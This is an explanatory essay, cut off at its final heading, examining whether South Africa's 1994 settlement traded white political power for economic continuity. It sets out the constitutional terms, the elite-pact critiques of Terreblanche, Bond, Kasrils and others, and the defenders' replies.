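# Did South Africa's 1994 settlement trade political power for economic continuity?

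## What was agreed in South Africa between 1990 and 1996

Apartheid was the system of racial law under which South Africa's white minority governed the country from 1948 to 1994. It ended through talks between the white government and the movements it had once banned. The political and economic terms they worked out between 1990 and 1996 are known as the settlement. Every adult got the vote, and existing owners kept nearly all their land, companies and savings. South Africans have argued ever since about how those two results are connected, and in particular whether white leaders gave up political power to keep economic power.

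### Apartheid and the parties

The National Party, which built apartheid, represented Afrikaners, the Afrikaans-speaking whites who descend mostly from Dutch settlers. It inherited land acts of 1913 and 1936 that confined African landholding to reserves of about 13 percent of the country. After 1948 the party turned the reserves into ten "homelands" and declared four of them independent, though no other country recognised them. Officials removed black families from city neighbourhoods set aside for whites. In the mid-1970s the state spent more than ten times as much on a white pupil as on an African one. Job reservation kept many skilled posts for whites, and until 1986 the police could arrest Africans who were in town without the right papers. The 1996 census counted 40.6 million people, about 77 percent of them African and 11 percent white. Most of the rest were Indian or "Coloured", the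 official term for people of mixed descent.

The African National Congress (ANC) was founded in 1912. After the government banned it in 1960, it took up arms and operated from exile and prison. Its allies were the South African Communist Party and, from the 1980s, COSATU, the largest trade union federation. All three were guided by the Freedom Charter of 1955, which promised to transfer the mines, the banks and "monopoly industry" to the people as a whole. Beyond the Charter, the exiled ANC gave economic policy little serious attention until 1990, according to *Cadres, Capitalists and Coalitions* (van Wyk, 2009), a study of relations between ANC leaders and business.

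By the end of the 1980s, a handful of conglomerates controlled most of the Johannesburg stock exchange by value. Anglo American, the Oppenheimer family's mining house, had expanded from gold and diamonds into much of the rest of the economy. Sanlam began in 1918 as an insurer for Afrikaner savers and invested their premiums in Afrikaner-run companies. Rembrandt was Anton Rupert's tobacco and luxury-goods group. The conglomerates had no delegation of their own at the constitutional talks, which is one reason the meetings they held elsewhere have attracted so much suspicion.

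### From the first contacts to the final constitution

Business leaders met the ANC's exiled leaders as early as September 1985, when Gavin Relly, the chairman of Anglo American, flew to Zambia with a small group of businessmen and editors. By then, government officials were starting to visit Nelson Mandela in prison. Van Wyk counts at least 47 secret meetings by July 1989, when Mandela met the president, P. W. Botha. Afrikaner academics and ANC officials also held a dozen discreet meetings, mostly in England. At a more public conference in Dakar in 1987, ANC delegates told about sixty visitors from South Africa, at least half of them Afrikaners, that a future government would have to nationalise some industries, though not overnight.

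Neither side could win outright. In van Wyk's account, the government held power but lacked the legitimacy that the ANC had. Sanctions, wars in neighbouring countries and repeated states of emergency had worn down the economy. On 2 February 1990 Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, lifted the bans on the ANC and the Communist Party, and nine days later Mandela walked out of prison. That August the ANC suspended its armed struggle.

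Formal talks opened in December 1991, when 19 delegations met as the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). The talks broke down in May 1992 over who would write the new constitution and how much protection minorities would get. The National Party wanted an upper house with a minority veto, a three-quarters majority for adopting the constitution, and a compulsory coalition with a rotating presidency. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write the constitution. In June 1992, attackers killed 45 people in Boipatong township. The ANC accused the state of complicity and withdrew from the talks.

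Two moves that autumn brought the sides back together. In the Record of Understanding of September 1992, the National Party accepted an elected assembly, provided it was bound by principles agreed beforehand, and the ANC accepted a period of coalition government. The ANC's reasons came from Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party, whom the white establishment had long regarded as one of the most sinister men alive, according to The Independent. Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa* quotes his proposal for a "sunset" clause providing "compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years", and for honouring the existing contracts of civil servants, soldiers and police, or compensating them if they retired. The ANC's executive endorsed the idea in February 1993.

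A new forum of 26 parties met from April 1993. It made decisions by "sufficient consensus", which usually meant that the ANC and the National Party agreed. The forum adopted an interim constitution on 18 November, and the apartheid-era Parliament passed it in December. In the same weeks, the outgoing government took a loan from the International Monetary Fund with the approval of a multiparty council.

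South Africans of all races voted together for the first time in late April 1994. The ANC won 252 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party, 43. Mandela became president. With 63 percent of the seats the ANC could govern, but it was short of the two-thirds it needed to write the final constitution alone.

The new Parliament, sitting as a constitutional assembly, adopted a constitutional text in May 1996, and the National Party announced the next day that it would leave the government. On 14 June the finance minister, Trevor Manuel, announced an economic programme called Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR). In September the Constitutional Court sent the constitutional text back because parts of it broke the agreed principles. The court certified a corrected version in December, and it took effect in February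 1997.

### What went into law

A few clauses of the interim constitution contain most of the settlement's binding terms. Section 6 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1993* (Government Gazette, 1994) gave every citizen aged 18 or over the vote in national, provincial and local elections.

Under the power-sharing rules, any party with at least 80 seats could name a deputy president, and the National Party won 82. Any party with at least 20 seats could claim ministries in proportion to its strength. The number of seats needed for each ministry was the participating parties' total divided by the number of ministries plus one, which in 1994 was 377 divided by 28, or 13.46. This gave the ANC 18 of the 27 ministries for its 252 seats, the National Party 6 for its 82 and Inkatha 3 for its 43. The cabinet was supposed to govern in a "consensus-seeking spirit", but the minority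 parties had no veto, and the president decided who got which ministry if the parties could not agree. These arrangements gave the National Party much less than it had asked for at CODESA, and they lapsed after five years. Minority parties had more power on town councils, which needed two-thirds of their members to pass a budget until the final constitution changed the rule. Any bloc with more than a third of the seats could therefore hold up local spending.

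The settlement gave officials more protection than politicians. Under section 236, people who worked for the old state kept their jobs, and no one could cut their pensionable salaries. Their other conditions of service held until a later law changed them. The negotiators evidently expected some overly generous appointments and deals before the handover, because the same section let a judge-led commission review, and if necessary reverse, appointments, promotions and contracts made between April 1993 and September 1994. People often call both the job guarantees and the coalition "the sunset clauses", though only the coalition had a fixed end date.

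Later critics cite the property clause most. Section 28, in the South African Department of Justice's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), gave everyone the right to acquire and hold property. The state could expropriate property (take it under a law) only for public purposes and with compensation. If the owner and the state could not agree on a sum, a court would set one that was "just and equitable". The judges had to weigh the use of the property, the history of its acquisition, its market value, what the holders had invested in it, and the interests of those affected. Market value was thus only one factor, and judges could also consider how the owner's family had acquired a farm. Property had weaker protection than some other rights. A law limiting property rights had to be reasonable and justifiable in a democratic society and leave the core of the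 right intact, but a law limiting free political activity also had to be "necessary".

Other clauses provided for redress. Section 8 of the interim constitution allowed measures to advance people disadvantaged by discrimination and entitled those who had lost land under racial laws to claim it back. The final constitution kept a property clause that required compensation for expropriation, but added that the public interest includes land reform.

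Section 196 of the interim constitution required the Reserve Bank, the central bank, to protect the value of the currency "in the interest of balanced and sustainable ...". The bank was to act independently, but it had to consult the finance minister regularly, and an ordinary act of Parliament defined its powers. The final constitution kept that independence.

### What nobody wrote into law

Neither constitution forbade nationalisation, so a government willing to pay compensation could have taken over the mines. Neither capped taxes on wealth or limited the national deficit. In these areas the ANC's restraint came from its own decisions, whatever the reasons for them.

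Early in 1990 Mandela called a change in the ANC's policy on nationalisation "inconceivable". Two years later the party adopted guidelines called *Ready to Govern*, which promised compensation for property the state took. Van Wyk argues that the ANC effectively abandoned the Freedom Charter's socialism at this point, although the guidelines still listed nationalisation as one option for strategic sectors. In office the ANC nationalised none of the big mining houses or banks. It charged a one-off levy on companies and higher incomes in 1994 to help pay for the transition, and never introduced a general tax on wealth. Van Wyk also writes that the National Party had an assurance against the nationalisation of industry as part of the bargain. No clause records such an assurance, and historians disagree about what happened in the private meetings.

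The budget followed the same course. In 1993 the Macroeconomic Research Group (MERG), an ANC-backed team of economists, proposed a larger role for public investment, but the ANC leadership set its plan aside. GEAR committed the government to reducing the deficit and gradually lifting controls on moving money abroad, according to South African History Online's *14 June 1996*. An appendix to the programme, in Polity's *The Reprioritisation of Expenditure and the RDP Fund*, shows the deficit falling to 4 percent of national income in 1997/8 and then by half a percentage point a year to 3 percent. In *Stuck in Low GEAR?*, the economist John Weeks describes the package of deficit cuts, tight monetary policy and freer trade as orthodox, and contrary to the ANC's ideology in opposition.

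### What "elite pact" means

Critics of the settlement often call it an elite pact, a term from political science. Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter gave the term its standard definition in a 1986 book on how authoritarian regimes end. They define a pact as an agreement in which a select set of actors redefine the rules for exercising power and guarantee one another's "vital interests". The agreement may be private or public, and the vital interests need not be economic.

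The usual model of such a pact is Spain after the dictator Francisco Franco. Encarnación (2003) describes in *The Legacy of Transitions* how the Spanish left gave up revolution and accepted a king, while reformers from the old regime legalised parties and trade unions. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought pacts desirable where possible because they made a workable democracy more likely. But they acknowledged that pacts also narrow political competition, keep some issues off the agenda and "deliberately distort the principle of citizen equality". Other scholars warned of a "frozen" democracy that could not reform its economy later. Encarnación answers that this did not happen in Spain, and credits inclusive bargaining and parties with deep roots among voters. Linz and Stepan write in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that pacts can be anything from very democratic to very undemocratic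 in both intention and effect, so each has to be judged by its terms.

By this definition, South Africa plainly had a pact. The preamble to the interim constitution, in the Government Gazette, refers to "a solemn pact recorded as Constitutional Principles". Van Wyk, who on the whole approves of the transition, argues that there was both a written, public political pact and an economic one that grew out of dealings between ANC leaders and business. Almost everyone accepts that the political pact existed, but there is disagreement about the economic one and about whether the trade was fair.

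Sampie Terreblanche, an economist at Stellenbosch University, and others on the left hold that the ANC's leaders and white business made a pact that betrayed the poor majority. The charge dates from the talks themselves, when Noakes's *Which way to a democratic South Africa?* quoted Winnie Mandela's complaint that people had not made their sacrifices for power-sharing between "the elite of the oppressed and the oppressors".

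Defenders say the compromise was worth the concessions, and some describe the trade in nearly the same words as the critics. Campbell, in *Apartheid Ended With a Deal, not a Defeat*, writes that whites gave up political power in return for keeping their economic privileges. He adds that Mandela had little choice, since the ANC had come nowhere near defeating the state and both sides feared a race war. A third view is that ANC ministers chose bad economic policies in office, largely in the open, and that these choices explain what followed without any trade or secret deal.

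## The argument that whites gave up the vote and kept the economy

Sampie Terreblanche (1933–2018), an economist who spent much of his career inside the apartheid establishment, made the fullest version of the left's case. He taught economic history at Stellenbosch, the university that educated six of the country's white prime ministers. He belonged to the National Party and to the Broederbond, a secret society of influential Afrikaners, and sat on the board of the state broadcaster. He left the National Party in 1987, and two years later he helped found the liberal Democratic Party and became its economic adviser.

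He also took part in the discreet meetings in England between Afrikaner academics and ANC exiles. *Lost and found* (Padayachee, 2013), a review of two Stellenbosch professors' books on the transition, says South Africa's National Intelligence Service set up the meetings and Consolidated Goldfields, a British mining house, paid for them. The ANC's side included Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, both later presidents, according to Cornell (2013), a legal philosopher and friend of Terreblanche. Big companies liked Afrikaner reformers in those years. Terreblanche remembered them treating him as a celebrity, and Shell paid for a large anti-apartheid conference near New York in September 1987.

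He later fell out of favour. He attended the first six meetings with the ANC, but the organisers left him out of the final one, which Padayachee thinks was arguably because of his outspoken views on economic policy. He took no part in the negotiations of 1990 to 1994, and heard that senior people in the Sanlam group had opposed his involvement. So he knew many of the people he later accused, but he did not witness the events that matter most to his argument.

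### From an incomplete transition to a wrong one

Terreblanche's *A History of Inequality in South Africa* (2002) covers 350 years in which one elite after another took land from Africans and made them work on unfree terms. Its central claim about the transition, which Dollery (2003) quotes in a hostile review, is that the ANC and the corporate sector agreed to make economic growth the "supreme goal", ahead of everything else, including the ANC's traditional priority of lifting up the black poor. On this account, an African elite now ran the political system while a white elite still ran the economy.

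Terreblanche thought this arrangement was unjust and unsustainable, but that South Africans could still repair it. He called the transformation incomplete and wanted the country to replace what he saw as Anglo-American capitalism with continental European social democracy, with a larger state and a great deal of redistribution. As early as 1998, he and the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani had called for a Justice and Reconciliation Commission. The existing Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated killings and torture but, in their view, ignored the economic exploitation that had benefited whites in general.

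Ten years later, in *Lost in Transformation*, Terreblanche no longer called the transition "incomplete". As Padayachee puts it, he now considered it complete but wrong. He had also made the dealings between business and the ANC central to his account, which is extracted in Africa Is a Country's *The New South Africa's original 'State Capture'*. The chief actors on the business side are the companies of the "minerals-energy complex", a name some economists use for the mining, energy and finance firms, with their ties to the state, that they regard as the core of South African capitalism. From 1990, Terreblanche writes, these companies met ANC leaders regularly, first at the estate of Harry Oppenheimer, the former chairman of Anglo American, and later by night at the Development Bank of Southern Africa. In May 1992 the phrase "growth through redistribution" disappeared from ANC policy. The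 International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan of late 1993, worth $850 million, came with free-market commitments. In his view, GEAR completed this shift in 1996.

Padayachee finds this account compelling but complains that Terreblanche stops short just where readers expect his evidence for the night meetings. The book came out in August 2012, the month police shot dead 34 striking miners at the Marikana platinum mine, and the shootings brought it readers that a short book on economic policy would not normally get.

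### The steps of the argument

Terreblanche never set his case out as a proof, but it has a definite order.

1. By the mid-1980s the leaders of big business saw that apartheid was failing and had become bad for profits.
2. They looked for a political change that would leave ownership as it was.
3. Together with Western governments and lenders, they won over a core of ANC leaders.
4. Those leaders gained office and a path to private wealth.
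5. The deal therefore ruled out comprehensive redistribution.
6. Mass poverty persisted as a result.
7. Whites owed much of their wealth to seized land and unfree black labour, so it was unjust to leave it in their hands.

Few people dispute the first two premises, which are about motive. Terreblanche dates the turn to President P. W. Botha's "Rubicon" speech of August 1985, in which Botha declined to announce the reforms that business had expected. Gavin Relly flew to Zambia a month later. The reviewer in the Mail & Guardian's *Rich and poor* (2003) doubted Terreblanche's remedies but agreed that capitalists came to oppose apartheid because it was bad for business.

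Premises 3, 5 and 6 are about cause, and most of the argument depends on them. Everyone accepts that businessmen lobbied the ANC, but premise 3 also requires that the lobbying changed the ANC's mind. On premise 5, Terreblanche writes that the compromise "fixed" taxation and expenditure, but no constitutional clause did so, and after 1994 an ANC majority could pass any budget it liked. The premise holds only if private promises, or fear of what investors would do, constrained ministers about as tightly as a law would have. Premise 6 is counterfactual, since it assumes that a redistributing government would have left the poor better off. Terreblanche also believed that the poor had become poorer since 1994, which other critics of the settlement do not all accept.

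Some ANC leaders did become rich, but it is much harder to show the other part of premise 4, that the prospect of wealth motivated them in 1992.

Premise 7 is about justice and doesn't depend on the others. Accepting or rejecting the account of the night meetings doesn't settle whether whites owe a debt or whether peace justified the concessions. In a passage that Cornell quotes, Terreblanche points out that for the first seventy years of the twentieth century whites were about a fifth of the population and received more than 70 percent of the income. He concludes that a single system produced both white wealth and black poverty, and that it made whites rich "undeservedly". He therefore held whites collectively responsible, including those who had never supported apartheid, and proposed a wealth tax. Dollery remarks, unkindly, that collective guilt is an understandable doctrine for a man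 who had himself served on boards under apartheid.

### Class interests and world markets

Other writers reach much the same verdict but rely less on secret meetings to explain the outcome. Patrick Bond, a Marxist political economist, worked for a group close to Johannesburg's township movements in the early 1990s. He helped write the social chapters of the Reconstruction and Development Programme (RDP), the ANC's 1994 election platform. In *Elite Transition*, Bond (2000) aims to move past talk of a nationalist "sell-out" and explain what the owners of capital needed.

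Bond's explanation starts from what Marxists call overaccumulation. Firms compete by investing in machinery, so they can soon make more than their customers can afford. Profits fall, and owners move their money out of production and into shares, property or foreign ventures. Apartheid made this worse, because it kept most potential customers poor while tariffs encouraged factories to make luxury goods for whites. By Bond's figures, the rate of profit in manufacturing fell from 40 percent in the 1950s to under 15 percent in the 1980s. Net investment in fixed capital dropped from 16 percent of national income in the 1970s to 1 percent at the bottom of the slump of 1989–93. Owners tried share speculation, subsidised factories near the homelands and housing loans in the townships, but each helped only briefly. They then needed export markets, so they had to get sanctions lifted by accepting one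 person, one vote. In return they wanted a government with accommodating economic policies.

Bond also notes that nationalist movements elsewhere in the region had made the same shift from self-reliance to free-market reform. It took about 25 years in Zambia, 15 in Mozambique and Angola, and 10 in Zimbabwe, but fewer than five for the ANC. He uses this to show how fast the ANC gave way, but it also weakens the more conspiratorial versions of the argument. Oppenheimer's dinners cannot be the main explanation if the neighbouring movements made a similar shift without them.

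In *South Africa Pushed to the Limit*, Hein Marais, a South African writer on political economy, gives more weight to the ANC's own weaknesses. He notes that the movement neglected economic policy in exile and kept its unity partly by leaving class out of its analysis and treating the apartheid state as the source of poverty. This analysis, he argues, invited a settlement with deep political changes and few economic ones. The collapse of the Soviet bloc then removed the obvious alternative model. Business groups filled the gap with seminars, scenarios and trips abroad, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs trained ANC economists who later took senior posts at the Treasury and the Reserve Bank. Little of this was hidden, and Sanlam's planners boasted in print of the "close working relationship" among the ANC, the World Bank and business organisations.

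Marais calls it a mistake to find "the seeds of betrayal" in conciliation itself. He is concerned with which classes the new order would favour, and he thinks this was still undecided when the ANC took office in 1994. By 1996, he writes, economic policy served domestic and foreign capital first, along with the ambitions of a new black capitalist class. His argument is close to those that blame bad policy without assuming a secret deal, because he thinks an elected government made the most important choices.

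The Marxists also want different things from Terreblanche, who called himself a "social-democratic capitalist" and would have left the mines in private hands, under heavier taxes and tighter rules. In *Undermining liberation*, an admiring review of Terreblanche's *Lost in Transformation*, Bond regrets that Terreblanche refuses to discuss who owns the means of production. They also disagree about welfare. Terreblanche found it "most laudable" that some 14 million people received state grants, while Bond suggests that the government had merely extended the old white welfare system to everyone, at lower rates. Cornell asks, more gently, whether any kind of capitalism can be democratic. If it cannot, a better bargain over taxes in 1993 would still have left the economy in the hands of its old owners.

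### A failure of nerve

Ronnie Kasrils makes the charge against himself. He sat on the ANC's national executive from 1987 to 2007 and on the Communist Party's central committee for about as long, and he was minister for intelligence services from 2004 to 2008. After Marikana he wrote a new introduction to his memoirs, and newspapers printed extracts from it. In one, *How the ANC's Faustian Pact Sold Out South Africa's Poorest* (Kasrils, 2013), he calls the IMF loan the ANC's "Faustian moment". In another, *ANC needs to restore its soul* (Kasrils, 2013), he explains that Faust gave the devil his soul for a promise of wealth and success.

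Kasrils says the conditions of the loan ruled out a radical economic programme. The ANC took on the apartheid state's debts, gave up nationalisation and a wealth tax, and excused companies from paying reparations. With the Soviet Union gone, its leaders believed they had no choice. Kasrils now thinks they were wrong, and writes that "we chickened out". He argues that the world needed South Africa's minerals and that the ANC had millions of people behind it, and he doubts that the old order had the will or the means for the bloodshed Mandela feared.

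Kasrils shared the responsibility, so his confession is some evidence of the leadership's state of mind. It is weaker evidence about the economic talks, because he admits that he left economics to the ANC's experts and says that most of the leadership never quite knew what was happening. For the night meetings he cites Terreblanche, who was not there either. Other evidence counts against his claim that the balance of power favoured the ANC. Marais quotes a November 1992 paper in which the ANC's executive, including Kasrils, described the movement as unable to defeat its armed opponents or adequately defend its own people. Political violence was then killing about 250 people a month. Kasrils himself allows that a negotiated end to apartheid had seemed too good an option to ignore, and Truthdig's *The Shifting Economics of the ANC* reports an interview in which he said that the ANC had made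 its pact partly to avoid civil war.

Before the 2014 election, Ronnie Kasrils and a few other veterans urged voters to withhold their support from the ANC, as Spector (2014) reported in *Ronnie Kasrils and the God that Failed*.

### Buying off the leaders

Moeletsi Mbeki, a commentator and Thabo Mbeki's younger brother, published *Lost in Transformation* and supplied part of its argument. He argues that business took the initiative. In his account, company leaders foresaw that a black government would ask questions such as whether to tax rich whites and how heavily. They offered a small part of their assets to individual leaders of the liberation movements, who in return would leave the business environment as it was. He says this was the origin of black economic empowerment (BEE), the policy of moving shares and management posts to black South Africans.

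Mbeki's chief example is the company New African Investments, or Nail. Sanlam controlled an insurer, Metropolitan Life, whose policyholders were 85 percent black. Sanlam's executives created a small package of shares with enough extra voting rights to control the insurer. The Industrial Development Corporation, a state lender, then financed a group of politicians from the ANC and the rival Pan Africanist Congress to take over the package. According to Mbeki, Metropolitan Life itself had to repay the loan. The new owners became multimillionaires, although Sanlam's staff had done all the work.

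He thinks that, besides protection from nationalisation, the companies gained influence over economic policy, priority for government contracts, and permission to move abroad. Within five years of 1994, Anglo American, Old Mutual, Billiton, South African Breweries and Dimension Data had all moved their head offices and main share listings to London.

Left-wing critics often quote Mbeki, but he is not one of them. In his book *Architects of Poverty*, quoted by Inter Press Service, he argues that BEE "strikes a fatal blow against the emergence of black entrepreneurship" because it rewards political connections over building a business. He would abolish it. He has also said, in an article on Magzter, that the 1994 election moved political power from property owners to people who own no assets. He believes politicians without property enrich themselves from state revenue and end up fighting the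 poor for it. Terreblanche feared that the owners still governed from behind the scenes, while Mbeki is at least as worried about a government whose members have no stake in production.

The Nail deal shows how a company could make politicians rich. That isn't enough to establish premise 3, because the story of Metropolitan Life doesn't show that the people who got the shares were making economic policy, or that the policymakers expected shares of their own.

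### From argument to slogan

Julius Malema made this charge an election issue. As leader of the ANC's Youth League, he campaigned to nationalise the mines. Bond writes that Cyril Ramaphosa, a former miners' leader who had become a businessman and would later be president, helped drive Malema out of the party, and that the mining companies' association helped pay for the ANC's own research on nationalisation. After the ANC expelled him in 2012, Malema founded the Economic Freedom Fighters, who want the state to take over mines and banks and to expropriate land without compensation. They won about 6 percent of the national vote in 2014, 11 percent in 2019 and under 10 percent in 2024.

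*Why South Africa should undo Mandela's economic deals*, an article in The Conversation, lists Malema among the deals' critics, with Terreblanche, Kasrils and Winnie Madikizela-Mandela. It also quotes Jonathan Jansen, then head of the University of the Free State, who worried that student activists mentioned Mandela, if at all, as a sell-out.

The phrase "white monopoly capital" began as a term of analysis in the liberation movement. In 2016 and 2017 supporters of President Jacob Zuma used it to answer evidence that his friends the Guptas, a business family, had gained control over ministers and state contracts. A Gupta company was then a client of Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm that collapsed in 2017 over its racially divisive campaign. Zuma had been on the ANC's side in the talks that Terreblanche attended in the 1980s. Kasrils had attacked the Guptas' influence in print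 in 2013, and Malema also campaigned against them, so people who believed some version of the argument that whites kept the economy were on both sides of the dispute over the Guptas.

The slogan also leaves out Terreblanche's claim that the ANC's leaders were a party to the bargain and profited from it. Zuma's supporters instead portrayed the ANC government as a victim of white business, and so excused its leaders. The word "white" fits Bond's complaint poorly, because his complaint is about class and applies to black shareholders and directors as well.

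### Deceived, bought or willing

The critics disagree most about why the ANC's leaders went along, and Terreblanche and Kasrils each give conflicting explanations. Terreblanche writes that "false prophets" deceived the ANC with promises of foreign investment and jobs, and he also mentions subtle American threats to disrupt the economy if the ANC proved difficult. A few paragraphs later, he describes a quid pro quo that gave ANC leaders the chance to live like the white elite. Padayachee, summing up the 2012 book, reads it as claiming that at least some of the leaders were willing participants. Kasrils writes that the ANC's young economists were "either outwitted or frightened into submission", but also that its leaders, himself included, "readily accepted" the pact because they were eager for office.

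These explanations could each be true of different people, or of one person in different weeks, but they do not support the same charge. A minister who sincerely believed that low deficits would bring investment may have been mistaken, and the case against him is about economic policy. If he gave way because he had good reason to fear a currency collapse or a civil war, he may have done the best he could for the poor, as the settlement's defenders say. Only a minister who expected the poor to lose and took the reward anyway betrayed them in the full sense of the word, and a critic who makes that charge needs evidence of what the minister believed and wanted at the time.

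The accounts also differ on when economic policy was decided. Terreblanche says the mining companies were satisfied by September 1992 that they had constrained the ANC, Kasrils points to the loan of late 1993, and Marais thinks the matter was undecided until after the election. The later the decision, the less it looks like a term of the settlement and the more it looks like the policy of a government that voters could remove.

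### What other scholars object to

Dollery, an economist in Australia, criticizes Terreblanche's 2002 book from a pro-market position. He complains that Terreblanche hardly mentions the thirty-year debate between liberal and Marxist historians over whether apartheid harmed capitalism or served it. He also objects that Terreblanche does not say how much growth he would give up for greater equality, and that his programme begins with an appeal to whites to become more compassionate. The Mail & Guardian's reviewer accepted the history but expected social democracy to drive away foreign investors, at a time when even Sweden and Germany were retreating from it. Limb (2006), a historian who admired the book, noticed that it presents the black elite as the passive product of "entrapment" by white business, with little history or purpose of its own, a point that is relevant to the whole school.

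Reviewing *Elite Transition*, Freund (2001), a historian with left-wing sympathies, agreed with Bond that GEAR had failed, since the economy had grown slowly, attracted little investment and shed jobs. But he objected to Bond's explanation, writing that it substituted good and evil for analysis and drifted towards conspiracy theory. In Freund's view, the ANC's interest in socialism, as opposed to national liberation, had always been superficial, so there was less to betray than Bond supposed. Many left-wing intellectuals joined the new government because they had no real alternative once the trade unions had accepted the ANC's leadership, and because serving a democratic government was a lifelong dream.

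Freund also asked who was going to pay. The RDP's social chapters, some of them written by Bond, promised houses and services without ranking them by importance or connecting them to the economic chapters. Bond counts about thirty promises that the ANC broke, and Freund wonders whether the promises themselves were a large part of the problem. The government had also passed strong labour laws, against the international trend, and was spending generously on the poor compared with similar countries. Bond argues in the book that the RDP was realistic given the balance of forces at the time, but that is hard to judge without the costings that Freund found missing.

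Freund objects that the bargaining at CODESA and similar forums involved too few people to explain how a whole movement changed its ideology, and he notes that Bond admits as much. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a small group can change what a government does without changing what the movement's members believe. Marais reports that the ANC accepted constitutional independence for the Reserve Bank without ever having debated it.

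## The argument that the settlement was worth its price

In October 2013, a few months after Kasrils published his confession, Rob Petersen answered him at a public debate with Kasrils present. Petersen is a Marxist whom the ANC suspended in 1979 and expelled in 1985. In the 1980s he believed that no settlement would hold, and that state ownership under democratic planning could take the country forward. In *Was South Africa sold out in 1994?*, he says he was wrong on both counts. He concedes much to Kasrils, including that some ANC leaders were ready and even eager to sell out. But he thinks their eagerness made no fundamental difference, because there would have been no settlement if the ANC had insisted on nationalising the mines, banks and big industry. He argues that the result would have been civil war, and that even victory would have left the ANC governing a ruined country by force.

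On this view, circumstances forced the ANC to accept the economic outcome. Other defenders say that its leaders chose that outcome because they wanted something like it, or that the settlement left most economic questions for later governments to decide. If the leaders had no choice, they need only show that the alternatives were worse, but if they chose the policy, they have to defend it on its merits. If the negotiators left the question open, whoever governed next is to blame for what followed.

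### A war neither side could win

While the talks were still stalled, Joe Slovo argued that neither side had won the struggle, so neither would surrender at the table. The ANC therefore had to compromise, and should judge any concession by whether it would permanently block the advance to non-racial democracy. *ANC radical softens his line* (Carlin, 1992) reported that Slovo expected even 70 percent of the vote to give the ANC office without control, because the same people would run the army, the police, the courts and the civil service the day after the election as the day before. He thought most of them cared more about their pensions than about politics, and he described his motivation as "purely selfish", since guaranteeing the pensions would deprive a counter-revolution of recruits.

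Ben Turok, an ANC veteran and former MP, writes in *Explaining Mandela's Strategy in 1994* (2017) that the ANC had policy documents but no plan for taking over the administration and no trained staff to do it. He says apartheid officials therefore carried out the practical work of the transition, especially in the Treasury.

The ANC was also weaker than the size of its crowds suggested. Raymond Suttner, a former political prisoner who ran its political education from 1990 to 1994, admits that many activists had illusions about Umkhonto we Sizwe, its armed wing. The Soviet Union had cut its support and was encouraging neighbouring states to press the ANC into talks. Zibi (2026), in *Debunking the 'Mandela Sold Out' Myth*, adds that only Sweden could still back the movement, and that Swedish money wasn't enough to look after its thousands of fighters and exiles. Suttner (2016), in *Did Mandela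 "sell out" the struggle for freedom?*, notes that political conflict killed more people between 1990 and 1994 than in the whole of the 1980s, and that most of the dead were ordinary black people. Holding out for better terms would have risked more deaths, most of them among black people.

Kasrils replies that the ANC could have pressed on without these concessions if it had, in his words, "held our nerve". Turok discusses that phrase in *Reflecting on the Struggle for Democracy*, in an answer to the Canadian scholar John Saul. The events of 1992 count against Kasrils's claim. According to Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990*, some Communists wanted the ANC to copy the mass protests that had brought down East Germany, while Slovo and others were more cautious. That September, Kasrils helped lead a march on Bisho, the capital of the Ciskei homeland, where the homeland's soldiers shot and killed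 28 marchers.

Critics argue more convincingly that a stalemate constrains both sides. Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, recalls in his memoirs that he wanted to settle quickly "because the scales were tipping against us." If the government also feared delay, the stalemate explains why both sides made concessions, but not why they agreed on these particular terms.

Petersen's argument also addresses the most ambitious of the critics' demands. Terreblanche wanted a wealth tax, not nationalisation, and it is much harder to believe that the generals would have started a war over that. The danger also receded with time. By the time of GEAR, the ANC had been in office for two years and the National Party was leaving the cabinet. Fear of the army is a good explanation for the job guarantees, the amnesty and the coalition, but not for the deficit targets.

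### Money that could leave

Petersen's argument about the budget and the banks relies on a different constraint, the world market. He starts from the economist Allyn Young, who explained in 1928 why growth in trade leads to further growth. A larger market allows firms to specialise and to buy machinery that would be too expensive if they served a small one. The machinery makes goods cheaper, and rivals must join the larger market or fail. Petersen thinks this is why the Soviet Union collapsed even though it could put a man in space, and why China opened its economy.

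He says that closing off the economy would have kept South Africa backward. The government would have had to take over more and more of the economy, with growing corruption and repression, until cheaper foreign goods made the policy collapse. He also rules out milder measures, saying South Africa could not stop capital from leaving, repudiate its debts or fix its exchange rate, and he calls left-wing proposals of this kind "delusional".

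The American commentator J. Brooks Spector describes how ANC leaders came to think the same. Business leaders they met on foreign tours told them how fast money leaves a country that looks unstable. Spector (2015), in *Mandela's footprint and the great sell-out myth*, adds that security spending and interest on the national debt had left the state with almost no money, and that the minerals Kasrils was counting on could not come close to meeting the country's needs. The National Party had already learned what creditors could do when foreign banks refused to renew South Africa's loans after Botha's Rubicon speech. Many investors also thought Communists ran the ANC. Turok says it therefore hurried to put people whom foreigners trusted in charge of the Reserve Bank and the finance ministry. He cites Thabo Mbeki's biographer Mark Gevisser, who reports that Mbeki felt a "profound disempowerment"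 on taking office.

Critics can reply that some capital still could not leave freely in 1994, because exchange controls were in force and the conglomerates needed permission to move to London. Some money gets out despite such controls, and new investors avoid countries from which they may not be able to withdraw their money. Still, the ANC inherited more control over existing capital than Petersen acknowledges, and it chose to relax that control.

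The argument is also weak on debt. ZNetwork asks why the ANC agreed to repay the apartheid government's $25 billion debt, which Kasrils thinks creditors should have cancelled. Petersen asserts that default was impossible, but he ran out of time before he could explain why.

Critics can also question how much this reassurance achieved. In the Sunday Times' *Transcript of an interview between President Thabo Mbeki and Ms Qaanitah Hunter* (2019), Mbeki complains that some South African investors decided in 1994 that the transition was "too good to be true". Foreign executives on his advisory council kept asking him why the country's big companies held so much cash. Mbeki is criticising business, but his account also casts doubt on a strategy that depended on business confidence. A defender would answer that a more radical government would have attracted even less investment.

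Petersen excuses the ANC's leaders for not nationalising or defaulting, but he doesn't think that markets dictated everything. He calls the limits on a national government "to some degree elastic" and says that people have to test them by struggle. He also blames the ANC for never using Mandela's fame to campaign against the international race to the bottom in wages, taxes and safety rules. He says its leaders were too busy joining the capitalist club.

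### Whether the ANC had anything to sell

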